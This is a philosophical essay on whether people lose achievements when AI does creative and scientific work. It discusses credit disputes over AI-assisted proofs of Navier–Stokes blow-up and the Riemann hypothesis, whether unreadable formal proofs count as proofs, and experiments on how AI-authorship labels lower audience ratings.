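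Automation can lower the first three variables. People who maintain machines do less valuable work than those who make the product, just as a musician's road crew does less valuable work than the musician. People who follow a program's instructions lose the creative part of the job. In both cases, the machine does much of what used to connect the worker to the product. The commitment required also falls, since people usually buy machines to save effort.

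Automation may also shift a worker's effort to other parts of the job. An Uber driver no longer has to look for passengers or plan a route, but may drive longer hours and work harder to please customers. Danaher and Nyholm reply that working longer hours because of low pay doesn't make the work a greater achievement, and that putting more effort into a less valuable task can still leave the worker worse off. They think automation hardly affects how voluntary work is, because most people already have to work for money.

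People keep the most credit when they direct the machine, but how much they keep depends on the machine. An engineer who gives a robot a blueprint has decided where every part goes. AlphaGo's designers built and supervised the program but did not work out its strategies. Danaher and Nyholm conclude that directing an opaque learning system may be worth less than other kinds of directing. This matters for writers and researchers because the chatbots they direct are opaque in the same way.

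### Whether automation costs people achievements overall

The philosopher Daniel Tigard replied in 2021 that achievement gaps are not responsibility gaps in reverse, because the two problems differ in structure. One difference is that a person injured by a driverless car is owed an explanation or compensation, and may get neither if nobody is responsible. Nobody is wronged in this way when a machine does something good and no one can take the praise. But Danaher and Nyholm could drop the comparison and keep the rest of their argument. Scripter (2024) reports in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* that Tigard accepts that automation can make people miss chances to achieve something at work.

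Scripter finds the argument ambiguous. It could mean that some achievements will disappear, which he accepts, or that people will have fewer opportunities for achievement at work overall. The second claim requires evidence that automation removes more opportunities than it creates, and he describes two ways it can create them.

Machines can spread achievements to more people. With a good diagnostic program, a doctor in rural West Virginia might recognise cancers as reliably as a specialist in New York. The specialist's skill would matter less, but more doctors would save lives. Scripter considers the objection that saving lives this way would be too easy to be an achievement, like healing people by a miraculous touch. He answers that diagnosis is only one part of treating a patient and much of the rest is still difficult.

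Scripter is right that this would be good for patients, but it is less clear that the doctors would achieve more. If a patient survives because the program spotted a tumour that the doctor would have missed, the output is more valuable but the doctor's share in it is smaller. Counting every extra life saved as the doctor's achievement gives nearly all the weight to the value of the output.

People can also replace the achievements that machines take over with new ones. An economist told Scripter that statistical software had taken over difficult, tedious calculations and given researchers more time to think about their models. Bank tellers likewise spent more time advising customers once cash machines handed out the money. This is a better reply because people do the new tasks themselves, but it works only while there are worthwhile tasks that machines do not also take over. That condition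 is harder to meet in mathematics now that AI systems can find a strategy, carry out the proof and check it.

Scripter also thinks Danaher and Nyholm misdescribe one of their main examples, the Amazon warehouse worker who follows a scanner's instructions at each step. Choosing a route between shelves was never much of an achievement. Picking goods at high speed is still exhausting, so on Bradford's theory the job may involve as much achievement as before. But the worker has lost control over the work, because the scanner determines each step and lets managers track the worker's speed. Scripter calls this loss an autonomy gap. He warns that a company that mistakes it for an achievement gap might offer prizes for the fastest picker and leave the surveillance in place.

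This diagnosis fits the warehouse better, but it doesn't fit most writers and scientists who use AI. A novelist can be free to reject any sentence a chatbot offers and still end up having written very little of the book. That novelist has full control but has achieved less, which is the kind of loss Danaher and Nyholm had in mind.

### A novelist who works with a chatbot

Suppose a novelist spends three months planning a book about two sisters who inherit a ferry. She outlines forty scenes, asks a chatbot for four drafts of each, picks the best and rewrites about a third of the sentences. In scene nineteen, the chatbot has the younger sister sell the ferry's bell. The novelist had not thought of this, but she likes it and changes six later scenes to use it.

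The book may well be more valuable with the chatbot's help, because the chatbot may write better descriptions than she does. But Danaher and Nyholm also ask how valuable a person's own contribution is. She came up with the plot, made the choices and rewrote sentences. If the plot is the best thing about the book, she made the most valuable part.

The writer's causal contribution varies from one part of the story to the next. She is responsible for the plot in the ordinary way. The machine came up with the sale of the bell, which she could not have predicted from her request. Keeping it took judgment if she knew what the story needed and would have rejected a worse idea. The later scenes that depend on the bell are largely her work. Her claim is weakest for the sentences she accepted unchanged.

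She puts in less effort than if she had written every draft herself. If she has already published ten novels, the years she spent learning to tell a good scene from a bad one also count as effort, like the runner's training. If she asked for forty drafts when four would do, she would spend more hours without achieving more. Her work is voluntary because she chose to do it this way. It would be a little less voluntary if her publisher had demanded three books a year and left her no other way to deliver them.

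She has achieved nearly as much in constructing the story as she would have alone, but much less in writing the prose, and a single verdict would hide this difference.

Now suppose the chatbot writes the outline and she writes every sentence. In Danaher and Nyholm's terms she is following orders, a role they consider less valuable than directing. That ranking suits a car factory, where the design is the creative part and assembly is physical labour, but it suits fiction badly. Shakespeare took many of his plots from other writers, and few people think writing the plays was the lesser part of the work.

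### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026 a quarrel broke out over credit for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem asks whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed somewhere in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. The Euler equations describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out motion. Either set of equations can be studied with or without a smooth outside force. The official problem allows a force, which Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls a controversial loophole.

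Press reports often treat several results as one. Readers can tell them apart using OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) and Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

| Blow-up result | Made public in 2026 | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Euler with a force | 7 September | Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with AI |
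| Navier–Stokes with a force | 8 September | OpenAI's system, which its staff directed |
| Euler without a force | 8 September | OpenAI's system |
| Euler without a force, in a human-readable proof | 20 November | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, with AI |
| Navier–Stokes without a force | 20 November | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with AI |

Alpöge is the Anthropic mathematician who also produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Buckmaster is a professor at New York University. They had worked together privately for about a year and had their first Euler result by 15 August, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026). They were still turning the AI-generated argument into readable papers when a rumour spread that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. OpenAI says it started work on 1 September because of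 this rumour and later realised it was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. By its account, its system found the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September.

Buckmaster announced the Euler result late on 7 September, New York time. OpenAI's announcement came 12 hours later, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI accepts that Alpöge and Buckmaster were first to solve the Euler problem with a force, and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before its release. But Buckmaster says he and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company admits it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models.

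The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI's staff did. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Alpöge that the system had produced the proof "with very little human input", and Buckmaster says this turned out to be untrue. By OpenAI's own account, staff directed the agents a good deal. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups of AI agents, and nearly 100 agents solved the unforced Euler problem in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other Millennium problems, showed them the Euler solution and passed useful ideas between groups. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once.

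Bubeck also says that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not contribute meaningfully to the mathematics. Both statements can be true, because the staff acted like the head of an institute who moves researchers to the most promising project without being able to do the research. Their contribution was significant and deliberate, but it was to organising the search rather than to the mathematics. It took them less than a week and a great deal of computing, which was an expense for the company more than for any person.

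Alpöge and Buckmaster have a stronger claim to the mathematics of their own results, although AI did much of the work there too. In a post about the first Euler result, Tao (2026) wrote that the arguments contained significant AI input and that the authors had spent weeks reworking them. Buckmaster explained some of the key ideas to him over the phone. This shows that Buckmaster understood the proof, whereas OpenAI's staff might have struggled to understand theirs. It does not show who thought of the ideas, since people can learn to explain ideas they did not have themselves.

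Tao's wording in November is also careful. He says that Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu "have written" the Euler proof but that Alpöge and Buckmaster "have generated" the Navier–Stokes proof, which still needs a proper write-up. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that Buckmaster said that after September they could not risk waiting to polish it.

The most bitter argument was about authorship. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Bubeck denies ever asking to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. He says they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as lead author, and he thought an employee of a rival company shouldn't be an author of OpenAI's work. Both accounts could be true if Buckmaster was talking about the rewrite, but no outsider can confirm what they said in private.

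The offer was strange, whatever the motive. Bubeck had written to Alpöge that "all the academic accolades" would go to him and Buckmaster, but neither had found OpenAI's proof. Making it readable to mathematicians would have been a separate achievement. OpenAI could give up the prize money or put another name on the paper, but that would not change who discovered the proof.

### Who else could claim the achievement

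The system contributed the most to OpenAI's proof, and its success was hardly luck. It does less well on the other variables. The agents gave up nothing to study fluids, and they worked on whatever the staff assigned them. It is also unclear which agent or group of agents would get the credit, since they exchanged 2.7 million messages while solving the problem. Danaher and Nyholm define achievements as results of human activity, so they exclude the system by definition, without a separate argument.

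The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello et al., 2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, holds that credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". It says a paper's authors should answer for its correctness and citations. This is a sensible rule for publishing, because somebody has to deal with complaints. But a person can take responsibility for a proof without having discovered it, just as an editor can for an article somebody else wrote.

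The developers can take credit for building a system that solves famous problems, which is a great achievement. They have a weaker claim to the proof itself, for the same reason that AlphaGo's designers cannot claim its moves. OpenAI's paper nevertheless lists the company as its only author. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay signed by "a worried Belgian researcher", objects that this makes it impossible to tell where the strategy came from and what the company's researchers and the agents each did.

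Part of the strategy came from people outside the company. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing a way to produce blow-up with an outside force. As Tao explains, they start with a flow and repeatedly add small, rapidly varying corrections. The slower parts of the flow amplify each correction until it takes over, and then the next one can begin. The force in their earlier work was not completely smooth, and Alpöge and Buckmaster made it smooth. OpenAI's solution also follows a strategy closely related to one that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa suggested with Fan Zheng, according to the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026). Buckmaster has said that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal.

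These mathematicians have a real share in the achievement because they made an identifiable contribution to a goal they were pursuing themselves. Most people whose writing helped train the system have no such share, because each affected the result only very slightly, without knowing about it or aiming at it. They may still be entitled to payment, or to refuse the use of their work, but neither entitlement means that they helped solve the problem.

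Many cases will fall between these two, because a system can use somebody's idea without naming its source. Howlett writes in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the origins of AI's mathematical ideas are notoriously hard to trace. Similarly, if the novelist's chatbot adapted the sale of the bell from a published story, that story's author deserves some of the credit, but the novelist and her readers may never find out.

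Some part of the result may also be nobody's achievement. Suppose OpenAI's proof contains a decisive step that is not in the work of Córdoba and his colleagues. The staff did not think of it, and the system may not be capable of achievement. If so, that step would be an achievement gap, even though people achieved a great deal before and after it. Credit does not have to add up to a fixed total, so the people most closely involved need not be credited with the step. The Leiden Declaration recommends that authors who cannot trace the sources of a result say so in the paper.

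## Discovery without a human discoverer: mathematics and science

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof settles its question even if nobody can claim the decisive step. A discovery can be worth having in four ways:

- it establishes a truth that people did not know or could not be sure of;
- it has uses, such as curing a disease or helping to prove something else;
- it lets people understand why something is so;
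- it makes somebody the first to have found it.

Whether a result is true or useful does not depend on who or what discovered it. A theorem follows from the axioms or it doesn't, and a drug stops an infection because of what its molecules do. The author's name can serve as evidence that a result is correct, but only until someone has checked the work. An editor who receives an unchecked proof of a famous conjecture may reasonably trust a professor more than a stranger, and a chatbot less than either.

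The value of being first depends entirely on who the author is, and a machine that makes a discovery first takes that chance away from everyone else. A discovery adds to understanding only if somebody understands it, but that person need not be the discoverer. Nearly everyone who knows why there are infinitely many primes learned it from a teacher or a book, and that doesn't make their understanding any worse.

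When a person makes a discovery, at least one person usually understands it from the start. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 established the hypothesis's truth within a day, but people have only begun to understand it.

### What the Riemann hypothesis says

A prime number, such as 2, 3, 5 or 7, has no factors except 1 and itself. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many there are up to any number x. Up to a million, it gives about 78,628, which is about 130 more than the true count of 78,498.

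In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected these errors with the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Here s can be a complex number, a point in a plane with a real and an imaginary part. The sum works only where the real part is greater than 1, but mathematicians extend the function to the rest of the plane in a standard way. The hypothesis is about the zeros, the points where the function equals 0. Some of them, at −2, −4, −6 and so on, are easy to find. Riemann conjectured that all the others have real part 1/2, which would put them on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that this would give the tightest possible limit on how far the count of primes can be from its expected value.

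Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error for any x from 2,657 upwards is less than √x · ln(x) / (8π). For a million, that is about 550. Yates mentions hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and all of them became unconditional on 20 November 2026. The missing proof came from work with an AI system, but that made no difference to Schoenfeld's result.

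Still, the truth of the hypothesis was less surprising than its fame suggests. Pagel calls it almost the least interesting part of the event, because hardly anyone had thought the hypothesis false and computers had confirmed it for the first 12 trillion relevant cases. The answer was more surprising for the Jacobian conjecture, a claim in algebra about when polynomial formulas can be undone by other polynomial formulas, because most mathematicians believed it until Alpöge disproved it in July.

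The known uses of the Riemann hypothesis are mostly within mathematics. Yates does not expect the proof to change many people's lives soon, though he compares it to knowing the structure of the atom before anyone had nuclear power.

### Seventeen million lines of code

Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people had ever written. The code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions.

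*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the note. Its timeline runs from OpenAI's announcement of a result on 6 October to the generalised hypothesis on 16 November. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting, and he steered Claude towards a comparable situation for the Riemann problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Claude suggested, for example, treating a sum of length X by chaining together √X operations called theta lifts, or a thousand of them for a sum of length one million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

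A human therefore discovered part of the proof's strategy. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have found the proof without months of guidance from Alpöge. Other results are closer to discovery by machine alone. Most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta article that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

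Few people expected the proof so soon. Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that in October Tao had said on a podcast that AI still could not make headway on the Riemann hypothesis, and had predicted that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. In March Tao had suggested that solving such a problem would probably require mathematicians to invent a new type of mathematics or link fields that nobody had linked before. So far mathematicians have found no new type of mathematics in the proof, but most of it remains unread.

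According to Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, the AI also generated a written draft of some 250,000 pages. Alpöge considered it "slop", did not want to dump it on other mathematicians, and released only the code.

### What a formal proof gives a reader

The idea of a formal proof is about a century old. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives David Hilbert's definition, in which a proof is a list of statements ending with the theorem. Each statement must either be an axiom or be a statement B that follows from two earlier ones, A and "A implies B". Checking such a list requires no knowledge of the subject, so a computer can do it. Lean works on the same principle, with a small program called a kernel that checks every step.

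Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who writes the Xena blog, had posted four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four:

- *Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis?* It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had vetted it.
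- *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people ran it and reported no errors.
- *Does it prove that exact statement?* Two independent programs compared the two and found that it does.
- *Does it exploit a fault in the checker?* Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, if set theory is sound.

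This is stronger evidence than referees could normally give for a long proof. Anyone with enough computing power can also repeat the checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein describes repeating them at the University of Waterloo and publishing the scripts.

But a successful check doesn't show why the hypothesis is true. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard himself as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." The code contains every step but doesn't distinguish routine calculations from ideas that number theorists could use elsewhere. Cutts estimates that reading it all at the speed of ordinary prose, without pausing to think, would take more than 13 working years.

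The check also covers only the code, not any written argument that comes with it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement does not correspond to the written one. A reader who studied the written proof because Lean had checked "the proof" would have had no guarantee that the written version was correct. Alpöge avoided this problem by not releasing a written proof.

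### Tao on being first and digesting proofs

Buzzard's remark assumes that mathematicians want more than a correct answer. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the written version of his congress lecture, explains why they seldom had to say so. Solving a hard problem usually meant inventing a technique, which other people then learned, taught and applied. The number of problems solved was therefore a fair measure of progress in general. Tao thinks AI can break this link, because a system that people train and reward for solving problems may produce solutions without the rest. (He cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.)

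Tao breaks problem-solving down into five stages. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis went through two of them in days.

| Stage | The Riemann hypothesis by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finding a proof | Alpöge and Claude, by 16 November |
| Verifying it | The Lean and Mathlib communities, by 21 November |
| Explaining it clearly | Partial guides, largely drafted by AI |
| Getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it | They accept that it is correct, but are only beginning to digest it |
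| Making it part of the standard theory | Still to come |

Tao considers the last stage the most valuable. In it, mathematicians give a result "its right proof rather than its first proof", connect it to related results and put it in the textbooks. He wants mathematicians to attach less prestige to being first and more to explaining, refereeing and rewriting. As a rule of thumb, he thinks authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He regards a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

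"Incomplete" is a good word because it does not cast doubt on the theorem. The rule about publication is harder to defend. If Alpöge had kept the code to himself until he could explain all of it, nobody else could have started work. Because he released it, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, had a version of about 300,000 lines within five days, McBurnett reports. Within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to further families of functions, though its results rely on three published theorems that nobody has yet formalized. A journal could reasonably follow Tao's rule for papers while mathematicians openly share unexplained proofs, labeled as not yet understood.

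### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

For Tao, the code is a proof that still needs explaining. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object to calling it a proof in the first place. Their argument is roughly this:

1. A proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can check it themselves.
2. They can do this only if the proof is intelligible and people can share its ideas with one another.
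3. Nobody can follow 17 million lines of AI-generated code.
4. The code therefore does not do what mathematicians need a proof to do.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg had said much the same a year before the announcement. Cutts reports that when Ellenberg was asked about a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he answered that it would not be a proof and "I just don't care that that exists". By Hilbert's definition, however, the code would be a perfect example of a proof.

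Long human proofs are a problem for De Toffoli and Duede. The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, took about a hundred mathematicians several decades and fills more than 10,000 journal pages. Specialists announced in the early 1980s that it was complete, but Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed a large gap only in 2004, in two volumes totaling well over a thousand pages. Meanwhile, other mathematicians had been using the theorem on the specialists' word. Each of them could in principle have checked the proof, but at ten pages a day that would have taken about four working years, less than Cutts's thirteen but far more than most people would spend.

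De Toffoli and Duede allow that mathematicians often have to trust each other outside their own fields. They could add that every part of the classification had an author who understood it and could answer questions about it. This distinguishes it from the code that Alpöge released. But the difference only supports requiring that somebody understand each part, even if nobody understands the whole, and De Toffoli and Duede seem to require more than that.

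Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Vakil had planned to wait another year, and a colleague had already been reading the draft for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. About ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and one step that was equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so the argument assumed what it was meant to prove.

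People could read and discuss Masullo's draft, but it was wrong. This is consistent with De Toffoli and Duede's view that human proofs often contain gaps and mistakes, and that the community has developed ways to catch them. The episode shows that intelligibility and correctness are separate requirements. If the draft had been right, Masullo would have lost the race by a few hours, but many mathematicians might have valued his proof more than Alpöge's because they could learn from it.

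De Toffoli and Duede also overlook, in the first step of their argument, that someone can rerun the checkers without either taking anyone's word for the result or following the proof. Cutts compares this to using a telescope. Mathematicians used to be both the astronomer and the instrument, and they may now have to trust instruments as other scientists do. Astronomers value observations made with a telescope, but they still want a theory that explains them.

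De Toffoli and Duede have good grounds for saying that the Riemann proof does not yet give mathematicians all they want, but weaker grounds for refusing to call it a proof. Calling the triumph "empty" also leaves out the hundreds of results that no longer depend on assuming the Riemann hypothesis.

### If AI explains better too

Their view offers human mathematicians some comfort, because it leaves them the job of making sense of what machines find. Many others also expect mathematicians to keep that job. Ball (2026), in *Will AI kill off the mathematician?*, reports from a Royal Society meeting in October that the most sought-after skills will be explaining computer-made proofs and putting them in context. This expectation depends on AI being worse at explaining proofs than at producing them.

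Tao says AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares how far back AI and human proofs go for the earlier results they use. The average distance was 111.2 for AI proofs and 86.3 for human ones. That should make the AI proofs harder to read, though this is inferred from the distances. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) predicts that explaining a formal proof will be a much bigger challenge for AI than producing one, because explaining requires knowing the audience and the mathematical context.

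The guides to the Riemann proof support both sides. Rubinstein had Claude, Codex and Gemini write one, which had grown to 265 pages two days after the announcement. It is meant to read like ordinary number theory, but it still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. An expert had to direct the work and keep track of the gaps. But few people could have written a draft of that length over a weekend, and later systems will probably do better.

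If an AI system eventually wrote a clear 100-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis that any number theorist could follow, AI would have proved the hypothesis by De Toffoli and Duede's standard, because the proof would be intelligible and easy to share. Their definition gives people no permanent role as authors of proofs. Tao's proposal to honour explainers would have a similar weakness, because machines could win that honour too.

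People would still have to do the understanding themselves, just as a student with an excellent textbook still has to work through the exercises. If AI explained mathematics better, more people could understand more of it, which would be a gain on Thurston's view that mathematics should produce clarity and understanding. The loss would fall on people who take pride in being the ones who explain it.

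Explanations that read too smoothly can also mislead readers. Tao points out that human authors leave traces of their difficulties, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which warn readers to slow down. As a young man he scribbled frustrated notes on a paper by Jean Bourgain, and by struggling through such papers he learned how Bourgain thought. An AI that removed all these difficulties might leave readers wrongly believing they had understood. A good test would be whether they could apply the ideas to a problem the explanation did not mention.

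### Loss and welcome among mathematicians

Alpöge writes that the proof deprived him of "a principal guiding light", but he also calls it a dawn of something far greater across science. Yates compares the change to waking up to find that a mountain outside the bedroom window has vanished and that the other landmarks may go next. At a Royal Society meeting before the proof, Timothy Gowers of Cambridge asked what mathematicians should do if AI could do mathematics without them, while James Maynard of Oxford expected "a golden age of mathematical discovery".

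The most detailed case for welcoming the change comes from Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT, whose essay McBurnett discusses. (Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July, and says his views predate that work.) They predict the end of an "ownership culture" in which mathematicians compete to prove theorems first and gain lasting fame from them. They compare this to a city that uses gold as money until strangers arrive with a philosopher's stone, which makes gold so plentiful that nobody has a reason to fight over it. They want recognition to go to understanding, judgement and teaching instead.

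The comparison with gold works well for status. If anyone can get a theorem by asking, having one will impress nobody, though the theorem will be as true and useful as before. But some people enjoyed looking for gold, and a free supply does not replace the search. Etingof and Gerovitch also quote Jean-Pierre Serre, who on his hundredth birthday in September preferred to speak of the pleasure of "watching mathematics move forward". Serre won a Fields Medal at 27, and it may be easier to enjoy watching after a career like his than before starting one.

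Mathematicians are still interested in the Riemann hypothesis, even though they can no longer be the first to prove it. On 1 December hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. They already knew the hypothesis was true, so presumably most of them came to learn why.

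### AlphaFold and the value of a skill

Biologists went through a similar change several years earlier. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out a single shape in the laboratory can take months or years, so for decades research groups competed to predict shapes by computer. DeepMind's AlphaFold beat them all by a wide margin in 2020, and by 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for about 200 million proteins.

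Like the Lean proof, AlphaFold explains little. It predicts a protein's final shape without showing in detail how the chain folds into it. Its predictions are less certain than a theorem, and researchers still test them in the laboratory when the details matter. Yet few biologists dismiss the achievement, because someone designing a drug or studying a disease can use a reliable shape immediately.

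These benefits offset a loss like the mathematicians'. People had spent careers learning to predict protein shapes, and much of that skill is no longer needed. They may not have benefited themselves, since most of the benefits went to other biologists and will eventually go to patients. But someone who took up the work to help cure diseases can see that goal advanced. A number theorist who hoped to learn why the primes behave as they do has so far gained much less from the Riemann proof.

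Being first also mattered less for proteins, because there were 200 million shapes to predict and nobody could have become famous for each one. The Riemann hypothesis was a single problem that mathematicians had been trying to solve for 167 years. The credit for AlphaFold went to the people who built it, and two of them, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

### Regretting a cure

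In medicine, it seems unreasonable to regret a cure because a machine found it. Suppose a biologist has worked for twenty years on a cancer that kills 200 children a month. An AI system finds the cure, and she is sure she would have found it a year later. If she wishes the system had been switched off, she is wishing for about 2,400 more deaths so that she could make the discovery. No theory of achievement makes that wish reasonable. Even on Bradford's theory, which gives effort great value for its own sake, the harm of the delay would count against the overall worth of what she did.

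The biologist can be glad of the cure, though, and still be sorry that she did not find it herself. If a stranger pulls a child out of a river, the child's mother may wish she had been standing closer, without wishing that the stranger had stayed at home. The biologist's regret is about her own part in the discovery, and she can feel it while wanting everyone to have the drug immediately.

She might also regret that nobody knows why the cure works. That regret is reasonable even for somebody who cares only about patients, because understanding the cure could help doctors predict side effects or treat a related cancer. The way to gain that understanding is more research on the drug, whether people or machines do it.

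In pure mathematics, the wish that people had made a discovery before machines did is easier to defend. No patient would have died if the Riemann hypothesis had stayed open until 2050, and many mathematicians would have enjoyed the search. But some people who had wondered about the hypothesis all their lives would have died without knowing the answer, and any practical uses it may have would have come later.

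## How an AI label changes what people think of a work

The value of a story or picture, unlike that of a cure, depends heavily on how its audience responds, and that response can change when people hear that AI made the work. Events such as the AlphaPolis affair are poor evidence of how much the response changes, or why. Readers who turned against the novel may have objected to AI having written it, but they may also have felt cheated, or sorry for the writers who lost the contest. Experiments with AI labels can isolate the effect of knowing that AI made a work.

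### One set of paintings, two labels

In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) showed 149 people online 30 AI-generated paintings taken from a website. They randomly labelled each painting "human-created" or "AI-created" for each participant, so about half the participants saw it under each label. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they liked each painting, how beautiful and how profound it was, and how much money it was worth. If the average ratings for the two labels differ by more than chance can explain, the label must have caused the difference, because the paintings were the same.

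Researchers usually express this label effect in standard deviations (sd), which lets them compare studies that used different rating scales:

d = (average rating with the human label − average rating with the AI label) / sd

The standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary. A d of 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium. Bellaiche and colleagues found a d of 0.17 for liking, 0.22 for beauty, 0.47 for profundity and 0.61 for worth. People liked the paintings with the AI label nearly as much as the others, but rated them noticeably less profound and less valuable.

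AI made every picture, so we can't tell from the result whether AI paints as well as people do. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) points out that such experiments also can't show what people assume about an unlabeled work.

Participants in this experiment saw both labels, which makes small effects easier to detect but also encourages people to compare humans with machines. *Where does the bias begin?* made the comparison even more direct by showing 65 people AI-made paintings in pairs, one with each label. Other researchers show each person only one label, which is closer to how people normally come across a book or a picture.

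### Stories and poems

The first results for creative writing were weak. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) reported in *Art-ificial Intelligence* that an AI label made no meaningful difference to ratings of short stories, though it lowered ratings of emotional first-person poems. They withdrew the paper in June 2024, the same month they finished collecting data for a much larger study.

The larger paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), reports 16 experiments with 27,491 people. In most of them, each person rated a short piece by ChatGPT. The researchers told some readers that AI had written it and others that a person had. The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2 per cent on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

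*The authenticity penalty*, a summary for publishers, reports an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, with statistically significant effects in 14 of the 16 experiments. If two readers rate the same story, one seeing a human label and the other an AI label, an effect of this size means that the reader who sees the human label gives the higher rating about 57 per cent of the time, ignoring ties. The figure would be 50 per cent if the label made no difference.

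Some of the early experiments in this series were also inconclusive. In one with 2,755 readers, the AI label lowered enjoyment but had no reliable effect on ratings of quality or creativity. In the next experiment, which used stories from a newer version of ChatGPT, the label lowered all three ratings. The researchers suggest that better writing may have changed the label's effect, or that ChatGPT was no longer a novelty.

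The researchers also tested whether the label merely drew readers' attention to something mechanical in the prose. They gave 1,572 people stories that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition between 2018 and 2022 and were presumably written without AI. The label lowered the ratings of these stories too, by about 0.4 points.

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found that author labels had no reliable effect on ratings. They analysed answers from 254 people who had each read one of two very short stories by Anthropic's Claude. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.72 when the label named a human writer, 4.52 when it named Claude, and 4.37 when there was no author line.

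This is weak evidence against the larger series. The gap between the first two averages is about 0.14 sd. An experiment needs about 270 readers per label to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.24 sd, and this one had about 80. Todasco and Cesare acknowledge that they could have missed a small effect.

Readers also differed in ways the average doesn't show. Those with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend a story when it had Claude's name on it, but those with a high opinion of AI were not.

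### Attempts to remove the effect

Raj, Berg and Seamans spent much of their series trying to make the label effect go away.

| What they changed | What happened to the label effect |
|---|---|
| Characters were people, animals, aliens or robots | Smaller for aliens in one experiment and larger for animals in the next, with no stable pattern |
| Readers judged the piece as art, or for its quality and coherence | No reliable change |
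| Readers first saw an article about AI's emotional or intellectual abilities | No reliable change |
| The AI had a name, a gender and a picture | Larger in one experiment, but not in three later ones |
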